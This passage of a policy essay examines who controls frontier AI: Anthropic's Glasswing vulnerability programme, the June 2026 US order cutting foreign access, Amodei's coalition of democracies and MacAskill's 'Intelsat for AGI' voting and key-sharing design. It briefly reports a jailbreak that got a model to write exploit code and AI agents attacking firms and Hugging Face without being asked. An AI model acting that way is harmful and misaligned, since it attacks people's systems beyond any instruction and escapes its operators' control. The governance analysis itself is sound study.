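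Unnamed sources also told the newspaper that NATO itself and ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, had received access. If they were right, a company was setting the terms on which NATO got a defensive tool.

Washington had some influence over the choice, though how much is unclear. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a policy analysis written before the June expansion, mentions reports that the Trump administration opposed a plan to add 70 organisations. Its relations with Anthropic were already bad. In March the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the president had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, although several tested Mythos anyway. Anthropic says it planned the June expansion after weeks of working closely with the government, its partners and the security industry.

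Organisations outside the project spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and EU officials travelled to San Francisco to discuss joining. The company was still working on a formal scheme for deciding who could have its less restricted models.

### Repairs for anyone who installs them

Outsiders also use much of the software that the partners repair. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Anyone who installs the update gets the repairs, whether in Boston or Tehran. These repairs are a public good and the strongest argument that giving a defence to a few partners can protect many other people.

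Anthropic also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), Anthropic's first progress report, states that the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real flaws, 1,094 of them high or critical. By then Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

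Anthropic attributed the low number partly to timing, since maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But it admitted that the bottleneck was real, as many maintainers are volunteers and some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the data fishy and objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding details.

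By late summer there were still few repairs. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Garrity calculates that fewer than one finding in a hundred had led to a repair. That is a harsh way to count, because people had not yet checked most of the findings. Of the roughly 2,300 reports that maintainers had received and Anthropic had not withdrawn, 202 fixes would be about 9 per cent and 421 about 18 per cent. He also found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent.

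The largest figure in circulation is even weaker evidence about safety. Some partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), but Anthropic did not publish how severe the flaws were or what share had been fixed.

A fix also helps only those who install it. In 2017 self-spreading malicious code disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide, two months after Microsoft had released a fix. Just Security points out that many schools, hospitals and utilities run old systems that no longer get fixes. This is likely to be more common in poor countries. A published fix can even leave such users worse off, because an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Models like Mythos make that quicker and cheaper.

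### What stayed with the partners

Only partners could use Mythos Preview on their own private code. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. One analyst at the American contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, which the firm says used to take a larger team several months. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A bank in Nairobi benefits from this only if it buys from one of the partners.

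These benefits are a club good, and most of their value lay in having them early. The advantage was already shrinking by June, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and had gone to a larger group of trusted partners. Anthropic expected many companies to have such models within six to twelve months. A government outside the programme was therefore exposed for months while the partners were repairing their systems and it was not.

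Exposure was only part of the problem for China and Russia. Just Security expected them to fear that the United States and its allies would use the same models to attack them, and they had grounds for this fear. The Financial Times reported on 4 June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and had placed engineers inside the agency, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Together with Glasswing, this creates the same problem as a missile shield, because each flaw an American company repairs in its own systems makes America harder to hack in return, while an American agency has a better tool for hacking others.

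Information about unfixed software flaws is also sensitive. An executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse through which American agencies handle such information, and Anthropic later promised to take part. Outsiders cannot tell whether an intelligence agency will learn about a flaw in a widely used program before the program's users can fix it.

### The middle powers' choices

Most governments are neither leaders in AI nor regarded as adversaries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a comment that the London think tank published the day after the expansion, discusses these middle powers. It reports a fear that most governments, central banks and organisations will come to depend on American firms for their cyber security. According to Just Security, European officials were asking why a private American company should make decisions that so strongly affected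 their national security.

Chatham House sees two options for middle powers. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or they can coordinate with one another. An existing network for sharing information about AI risks, which includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan, could also share warnings and support cross-border emergency response teams. Countries that negotiate as a bloc could have leverage, because AI companies want their trust as customers and have no interest in a worldwide breakdown. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for use in a crisis.

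The think tank prefers coordination, mainly because alignment "does not guarantee access to the most cutting-edge models in a crisis". The American order confirmed this nine days later. But it also exposed a weakness in coordination, since a bloc gains little from a deal with a company if the company's government can overrule it. Sharing warnings and response teams would still be worthwhile, because neither requires permission from Anthropic or Washington.

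Countries remain dependent even after they get access. A senior official told The Indian Express that CERT-In, India's emergency response agency for cyber attacks, received Mythos but has tried it only on small sets of data. The model runs on servers that CERT-In does not control, and to search the software behind India's power grid with Mythos, the agency would have to show that software to a foreign company. CERT-In had also just disclosed that AI agents had broken into Indian firms' data, and the newspaper reported that these agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

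Poorer states without CERT-In's standing had fewer options. They could install the patches, wait for the models to become cheaper, or move their systems to the cloud services of existing partner companies. Just Security expects many organisations to move to the cloud, which would improve their security and leave a few large companies responsible for much of it.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

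At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access to both by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, adds that the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and calls the order unprecedented. The department used export controls, which require a licence before certain goods or technology may go to foreigners. They also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

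The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in. It therefore shut off both models for all customers, Americans included.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tried could produce the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model that the order did not cover. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release any models.

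Anthropic was defending its own product and ran those comparisons itself, so they deserve some caution, but its objection to the procedure does not depend on them. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process, set out in statute and based on technical facts. The stated worry about a way round Fable's safeguards also does not obviously explain why vetted foreign partners should lose Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round.

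The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but three days after the launch its British staff could not lawfully use the model. Australian security agencies could not use Mythos either, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a repost of an Australian newspaper report. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so a foreign partner still using Mythos Preview should have been able to continue.

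### How access came back

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that neither model still needed a licence, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

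It is less clear when Glasswing's foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to them. The next day it added a note that access to both models was restored, but the note did not mention partners abroad. According to the Australian report, the ban eased only "after a couple of months". That would make sense if the partners waited well beyond the formal end of the controls, though the reporter may have been imprecise.

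Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. In its account of the talks, Anthropic mentions the US government, Amazon and other partners, but no foreign government. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

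### What one government could take back

Firefox users kept the browser's 271 fixes after the order, and holes that partners had closed in May stayed closed. Washington could take back only the use of the newest tool, and with it the ability to search code written after 12 June. A guardian AI would be more vulnerable to such an order than Glasswing was. A software patch keeps working without the tool that found the flaw, but a guardian would stop watching for hidden laboratories as soon as somebody switched it off.

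The allies had no legal protection against the order. Glasswing's partners in friendly countries had no treaty and got no notice, whereas the United States gave Russia six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty. An American president might hesitate longer to cut allies off from a shared guardian, because that would break a promise between governments, but could still physically do so if the only copy of the weights were in the United States.

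A rule based on nationality would also be unusually disruptive for a coalition. The guardian's operators would presumably come from several member states, and an order like the June one would lock out everyone except the host's citizens, who would then be running the coalition's guardian for one government.

### Access in December 2026

In the months after the order, access to these models became easier and more formal. From August, Anthropic's larger business customers could use a separate product to scan their code with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access to the company's most capable models, which opened on 6 October. An independent researcher with a paid account and a government identity document can apply for the lowest, and the company aims to answer within two days. The middle level is for teams whose main work is testing defences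 by attacking them. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest, which covers tests on systems such as power grids and payments between banks, for up to 25 approved users per organisation.

OpenAI also gives users different levels of access. In September it said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

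The cheaper levels have turned much of the original club good into something many can buy, but access to the top level is still tightly restricted. Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government", so American officials would help decide whether a French grid operator could have the widest permissions to test French power stations. Anthropic can also, at its sole discretion, narrow or withdraw anybody's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. On 1 December unwire.hk reported that a newer model, Mythos 5.2, was available to vetted American public-sector teams on a cloud service reserved for US government work.

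Some allies want a firmer arrangement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argued after the November elections that Washington should not have withheld Mythos from its closest intelligence partners, and that Australia should have priority. Anthropic is considering Australia, among other countries, for its second model-training site. Hosting the data centres would give the Australian government some control over the machines, but no right to use the models running on them. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lifted the licence requirement for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". The controls had therefore covered transfers between users within a foreign country, so an American company running its model in Sydney would still have needed Washington's permission to let Australians use it.

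## Dario Amodei's coalition of democracies: mutual defence with membership open to others

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for democracies to develop and defend AI together, the same week that the US government cut foreigners off from the company's newest models. Under the plan, members would share advanced chips, deny them to adversaries, and use AI to protect one another. The group would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, until ideally every state belonged.

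Under Amodei's plan, each member would keep its own AI systems, and no guardian AI would act for the coalition as a whole. But a coalition like his could well build a guardian one day, and that guardian's mandate would probably cover whichever states the coalition had admitted. The plan therefore raises the question of whether a defence promise among a few states can expand to cover all of them.

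### From entente to coalition

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a term he took from the RAND Corporation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and slow its adversaries by denying them chips and the equipment to make them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries would eventually see that they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

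In January 2026 Amodei added a restriction in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". According to the technology news site The Decoder, the essay's central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists what members would do. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and coordinate export controls to keep both from adversaries. They would adopt compatible rules for testing dangerous models, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together against threats such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons. They would defend each other "with AI and from adversaries' AI" by producing enough cyber defences, drones and secure computing power between them, and by sharing intelligence. They would also spread AI's economic benefits, coordinate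 support for people who lose their jobs to it, and reject AI-powered repression.

The promise of mutual defence is looser than NATO's. Amodei does not say what event would oblige members to help, how much help they would owe, or where. He mostly describes work that allies do in peacetime. Each member would also keep "full authority over its own affairs", so no vote could bind a government. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent. An American president who had quarrelled with a member could cut off its supply of chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have the most leverage in return, because American chip designers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

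Amodei has a stake in the policies he proposes. Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But he also wants governments to be able to block his own company's models. His stake does not make his claims about China false, but it is a good reason to check them against other evidence.

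### Growing from an alliance into a universal body

Amodei's coalition would begin by practising collective defence, with members promising to protect each other from outsiders. If every state joined, there would be no outsiders left to defend against. Any remaining danger would come from members, which is the problem that collective security tries to solve.

Amodei's only rule about members' conduct at home is that they must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. He does not say what would happen to a member that broke the rule, attacked another member or ran a reckless laboratory. Admitting new members would extend protection to more states without changing whom the coalition guards against. NATO has enlarged many times, but its treaty still has no procedure for expelling a member.

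The founders could write rules at the start for dealing with a dangerous member, while they all trust each other and expect never to need them. If they waited until China or Saudi Arabia applied to join, the applicant would reasonably suspect that the rules were aimed at it. But early rules would apply first to the United States, which would have the most AI laboratories and the least need to accept the rules.

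The founders would also decide who gets in. Amodei would welcome countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they are prepared to meet the coalition's standards, but he does not say who would judge whether they had. Some of the standards concern safety, such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting incidents, and Vietnam could meet those without changing its form of government. The ban on repression would be harder for China's leaders to meet. Depending on how the founders defined repression, they could comply by accepting limits on surveillance, or only by giving up one-party rule. Universal membership is a realistic goal under the narrower definition, but under the broader one it depends on a change of regime in China.

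If members judged applicants case by case, they could be lenient with a useful supplier of minerals and strict with a poor country that had little to offer. Published criteria and an independent assessor would make this less likely, though the assessor might also find that a founding member did not meet the criteria.

Amodei argues that a strong coalition can "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression". This addresses hostile governments that never qualify for membership, but a country could also fail to qualify because it cannot afford to test models or guard data centres. It is unclear whether such a country could still buy chips, because Amodei would deny the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition in one sentence and only to "adversaries" in another. If he means everyone outside, the coalition would make a poor neutral country worse off, whereas an ordinary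 alliance mostly leaves neutrals as they were.

### When exclusion is meant to hurt

Amodei wants to make it "less and less attractive" to be outside the coalition. How much this frightens outsiders depends on what they lose. Higher prices for medicines would annoy a government without threatening it. But Amodei writes that a nation with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, so a government that believes him has to treat the denial of chips as a threat to its survival.

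If a country is one year behind and the controls widen the gap by six months every year, in four years it will be three years behind, a gap that Amodei expects to leave it nearly helpless. Its leaders would know their position was only going to get worse, so they would have reason to smuggle chips, steal models or, at the extreme, attack the other side's chip factories while they still could. The coalition would respond with tighter controls, which would widen the gap faster. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs article, criticises Amodei's January essay for leaving out this problem, known as the security dilemma.

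Amodei could reply that an outsider can end its disadvantage by joining. That is a good answer for Brazil or Indonesia, which could probably meet the terms, but a poor one for the Chinese government if joining means giving up power. A country willing to join would also need to trust the coalition to keep supplying it after it stopped investing in its own chips, and its government would remember that Washington had cut off allies without notice that June.

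The coalition's aim of putting excluded states at a disadvantage conflicts with its aim of reassuring them. It could reduce this conflict by keeping trade privileges and the newest chips for members while giving everyone its warnings, vaccine designs and software repairs. Outsiders would still have a reason to join, and fewer of their people would die if they stayed out. But denying them chips would still make them afraid, so some conflict would remain. It is worst with China, whose cooperation matters most.

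In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy on other grounds. He argues that it is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China, because people are closer to building human-level general AI than to controlling it. In his view, a coalition that won the race would have a machine it could not control.

### What the September essay adds

By September Amodei shared more of that worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third,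 democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

The third step would bring adversaries into agreements before they joined the coalition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would begin with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. Later the two sides might agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. He thinks a full pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. Meanwhile, he would keep the chip controls because he believes that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would create room to negotiate.

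This theory of bargaining is disputed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) supports it, arguing that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to skip safety tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. *2028* expects that with a lead of 12 to 24 months, the United States could negotiate from strength. But the country that is behind may see the offer as a way to keep it behind. The law scholar Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), expects Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that makes it permanently second, and wants Washington to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one.

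Policy writer Aditya Sinha's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, tests Amodei's approach against a formal model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model describes a race between two players who differ in capability and are unsure whether the prize exists. The outcome also depends on how much the winner gains and how much both lose if the technology escapes control. In one outcome both pause, in another both race, and in a third both would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

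Sinha argues that Amodei expects Subversion and wants to prevent it with chip controls. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to think a catastrophe would be worse than it had believed, not when it has fewer chips. The model has only two players and leaves out a great deal, including companies, allies and smuggling. Still, if it is roughly right, showing Chinese officials evidence of dangerous AI behaviour would do more to bring about a deal than more chip controls would, and the coalition would lose little by doing so. Sinha counts three paragraphs in Amodei's essay on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

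Verification is the other weak point. Amodei models the speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the superpowers capped missiles that satellites could count. But as Sinha points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

The Chinese reaction was hostile. The state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In a letter to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*), the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci thought it unrealistic to expect China to join talks after calling it authoritarian and a grave danger. He suggested starting from what both sides stand to lose. In *We Must Pace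 the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed the incident hotline that Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up, and wanted to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

A ban on AI help with biological weapons, if both China and the democracies enforced it, would amount to collective security on a single issue. It would apply to whoever broke it, and China could sign without becoming a democracy. That looks like a faster way to get a rule that covers everyone than waiting for China to qualify as a member.

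### Dangers that cross the coalition's borders

Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute welcomed Amodei's call for binding regulation but not the coalition. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), he objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alignment. Managing such risks requires verification, meaning the ability to see wherever the danger is, and legitimacy, meaning that those who must obey the rules have helped to write them. He thinks a closed group would struggle to achieve either. He also points out that developing countries, with their weak cyber defences and small health systems, appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits.

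Ryan instead proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, in which the most exposed states would have a central role in setting standards. A body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition would have the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits that verification is hard, and recalls that in 2001 the United States walked away from ten years of talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. He sees the difficulty as a reason to start early.

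The strength of Ryan's argument depends on the danger. Only a few countries can train the most advanced models, so the coalition and China could between them monitor nearly all of that work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic accepting that a pause would need laboratories in several countries to stop and to check on one another. Ryan's argument is much stronger for pathogens, because a private group making one could be almost anywhere, and the coalition would need help from police and health ministries in countries it had shut out.

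Nuclear history only partly supports Ryan's argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency did include rivals. But after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a small group of exporting states began coordinating controls on nuclear sales without asking the buyers. The closed group and the universal treaty have operated side by side ever since. Ryan also does not explain how his certifying body could restrict an American or Chinese system if that country's government objected, and the Baruch Plan failed over the same problem.

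### Whose safety the rules protect

Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University argue in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), published in Shanghai three days after the June order, that Amodei sets the limits of AI safety according to American security. Their best evidence is his proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic use while allowing them against foreign adversaries. They ask why a framework meant for humanity's long-term safety should stop at the border.

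Amodei's reason is that a country may need such weapons to defend itself, and his example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also wants their use to be accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers, and says that most of his recommendations apply beyond the United States. These are fair points, but people in an excluded state could not appeal to any of those overseers. The two authors are right about this gap, whatever a Chinese state university's motives for pointing it out.

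Their commercial argument is weaker. They claim that mandatory testing would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers, and so protect Anthropic from competition. According to The Decoder, the rules that Anthropic proposed would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. No university and few start-ups come close to those thresholds. They are more persuasive about the June order, which they take as a warning that supporting a government's strategy does not guarantee a company that government's goodwill.

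### Why start with democracies

The coalition's main attraction is that its members could begin now. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands already dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and their governments already restrict sales to China. These governments could tighten those restrictions without China's consent or a way to inspect Chinese data centres. A universal treaty would need both, and securing them could take a long time. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, was never adopted.

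Supporters also expect democracies to restrain one another. They sometimes do, but opposition from allies did not stop the United States from invading Iraq, and no ally could stop the order of June 2026. Restraint is more likely to come from inside each member. Amodei proposes, for example, that judges or a legal panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons.

Anthropic gives most weight to the argument that the alternative would be worse. Its May paper describes a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies have caught up with or overtaken American ones, and authoritarian governments set the rules and automate repression. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers are cautious enough. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation as of last year, and a US government centre found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests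 under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

These figures are a reason to want a lead, though the centre is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese products. But Anthropic's paper has only two scenarios, one in which democracies dominate and one in which the Chinese Communist Party has caught up or pulled ahead. It omits a third, in which neither side is far ahead and both accept limits that each can verify, as the superpowers did with missiles in the 1970s. Anyone who finds that outcome plausible has much less reason to make exclusion painful.

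### Rival groups of states

States have begun to organise along both lines, though not because of Amodei's writing. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Reportedly, 29 states signed up in July 2026. China presents it as open to all and especially useful to developing countries, so it offers membership to many of the states that Ryan says Amodei overlooked. It is not a defence pact, and China will have more influence than other members because it supplies the headquarters, the money and much of the technology.

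The United States launched Pax Silica with allies and partners in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It is the closest existing equivalent to the chip-sharing part of Amodei's plan, but it does not require its members to be democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, joined in January 2026, and India joined in February. Washington evidently cared more about capital, energy and reliability as a partner than about elections, and a coalition that depended on American chips would find it hard to set stricter terms for membership.

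Many governments will want to deal with both China and the democracies. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, predicts in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment will not sort themselves into two economic blocs. If Chinese firms offer them cheaper AI models, he writes, they will ignore lectures from Washington. Kenya, for example, could use Chinese models and American cloud services at once, as long as neither side forced it to choose. Amodei's coalition would force that choice if it denied chips to every country outside it, and Kenya might not side with the democracies.

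## Two draft treaties with a global purpose and few controllers: "Intelsat for AGI" and a US–China ban on superintelligence

Amodei's coalition would defend its members and hope to admit everyone else later. Two other recent proposals would have a global purpose from the start but leave a few governments in control. In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In January 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed "Intelsat for AGI", in which the United States and eight allies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keep a monopoly on it.

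Neither treaty sets up a guardian AI, though MacAskill's project might one day build one. MIRI's draft relies on inspectors and intelligence agencies, and without a special exemption it would ban the training run needed to build a guardian. But both proposals include treaty text, so readers can work out who could order what.

### Nine founders

Intelsat was an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes and lost its majority in 1973, when a permanent agreement replaced the interim one. MacAskill chose Intelsat as his model for an AGI project because a small group had agreed quickly and promised to renegotiate later. He sets out his version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He calls it work in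 progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than even experts can. The project would develop it "for the benefit of all humanity" and prevent destructive or destabilising uses of AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join. He would invite China as an ordinary member because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

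Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill hopes a big lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

The nine founders have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most people. He accepts it because he thinks the alternative may be a single country making all the decisions. He thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate but less feasible, and could get stuck in the Security Council.

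Countries would get votes according to their equity in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither attacked a member nor trained very large models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

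Half of the 10 per cent would be split equally among countries and the other half by population. If 150 countries qualified, Kenya would get roughly 0.07 per cent. Kenya would not sit on the board of governors, which is for countries that have put up more than 1 per cent of the investment.

### What the votes add up to

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The other shareholders together would have at most 48 per cent of the vote.

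Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. In the draft treaty text, these include which company builds the AI, limits on the principles it follows, when to deploy it, who is in good standing, how to enforce the rules, and amendments to the treaty. The United States could block any of them. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 points. The other founders together have 15, so the founders as a group would have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. If China bought all 23 points on sale and every country in good standing sided with it, they would have 33 per cent, just short of what they need to block the founders. They could block them if one founder of average size joined them.

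These sums assume that every share carries a vote, which is doubtful for two of the four groups. Companies cannot vote. The draft treaty text also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the shares of countries in good standing may not carry votes either. If the project counts only shares that can vote, the American position is much stronger:

| Who can vote | Total voting points | United States alone | All nine founders |
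|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in good standing vote, and countries buy all 23 points | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries in good standing vote, and companies buy all 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Countries in good standing do not vote, and countries buy all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Countries in good standing do not vote, and companies buy all 23 points | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the two rows where companies buy everything, the United States could take major decisions alone. It could also do so on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23 points, which is when the founders would probably choose the company and settle the AI's principles. The United States would lose its two-thirds majority once other countries had bought more than one point if countries in good standing can vote, or more than 11 points if they cannot.

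Counting every share, voting or not, would have the opposite effect. A major decision would still need 66.7 of the 100 points, but if companies held 23, only 77 could vote, so anyone who could withhold more than 10.3 could block it. The other founders could then block the United States, which they could not do if the United States could reach two-thirds alone. The drafters would need to add a sentence saying which shares count.

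As a second safeguard, MacAskill's main proposal requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. That is six of the nine, so the United States would need the support of five others, however the voting shares changed. The draft treaty text omits this rule, probably by oversight, since MacAskill presents it as a real constraint on American power. But amendments are major decisions, so under the text as written, a United States with 67.5 per cent of the votes could amend the treaty alone.

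### Keys that do not match the votes

The main proposal also has physical safeguards against the United States taking over the project once it has built AGI. If technically possible, the founders would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part of them, so that six founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, which suggests that any one of them could stop the project.

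Votes are weighted by shares, but decrypting the model depends on how many founders take part. The United States could therefore win an ordinary vote alone and still be unable to decrypt the model if the other founders refused to help. Six of the other eight founders could decrypt it and run it outside the United States, although the eight together hold only 15 per cent of the equity. Physical control would be much more equal than legal control, and this is probably the strongest check in the design. The draft treaty text also omits the keys and switches, although a government worried about American dominance would want them in the treaty more than anything else.

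Even with the keys in the treaty, the weights would be exposed at two points. First, the company that trains the model has the complete weights before anyone divides them. MacAskill's examples of such companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The order of June 2026 showed how quickly the US government can tell an American company who may use its models. Second, the data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so soldiers who seized a running data centre might get a working copy before an ally could throw the switch.

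### The pathogen example under MacAskill's draft

Suppose the project makes its AI a guardian, and the AI finds the private group from the earlier example, weeks from releasing an engineered pathogen in a host state outside the coalition. The group used AI to design the pathogen, so the case falls within the project's aim of preventing destructive uses of AI.

The draft also commits the project not to use AI to violate "any country's national sovereignty". Breaking into the laboratory's computers without the host government's consent would violate that sovereignty, and the text makes no exception for emergencies. If the host government refused to help, the project would have to stay out, even if the pathogen was airborne and would soon reach the project's own members. The same would be true of the mosquito-borne pathogen, which would kill people only in and around the host state.

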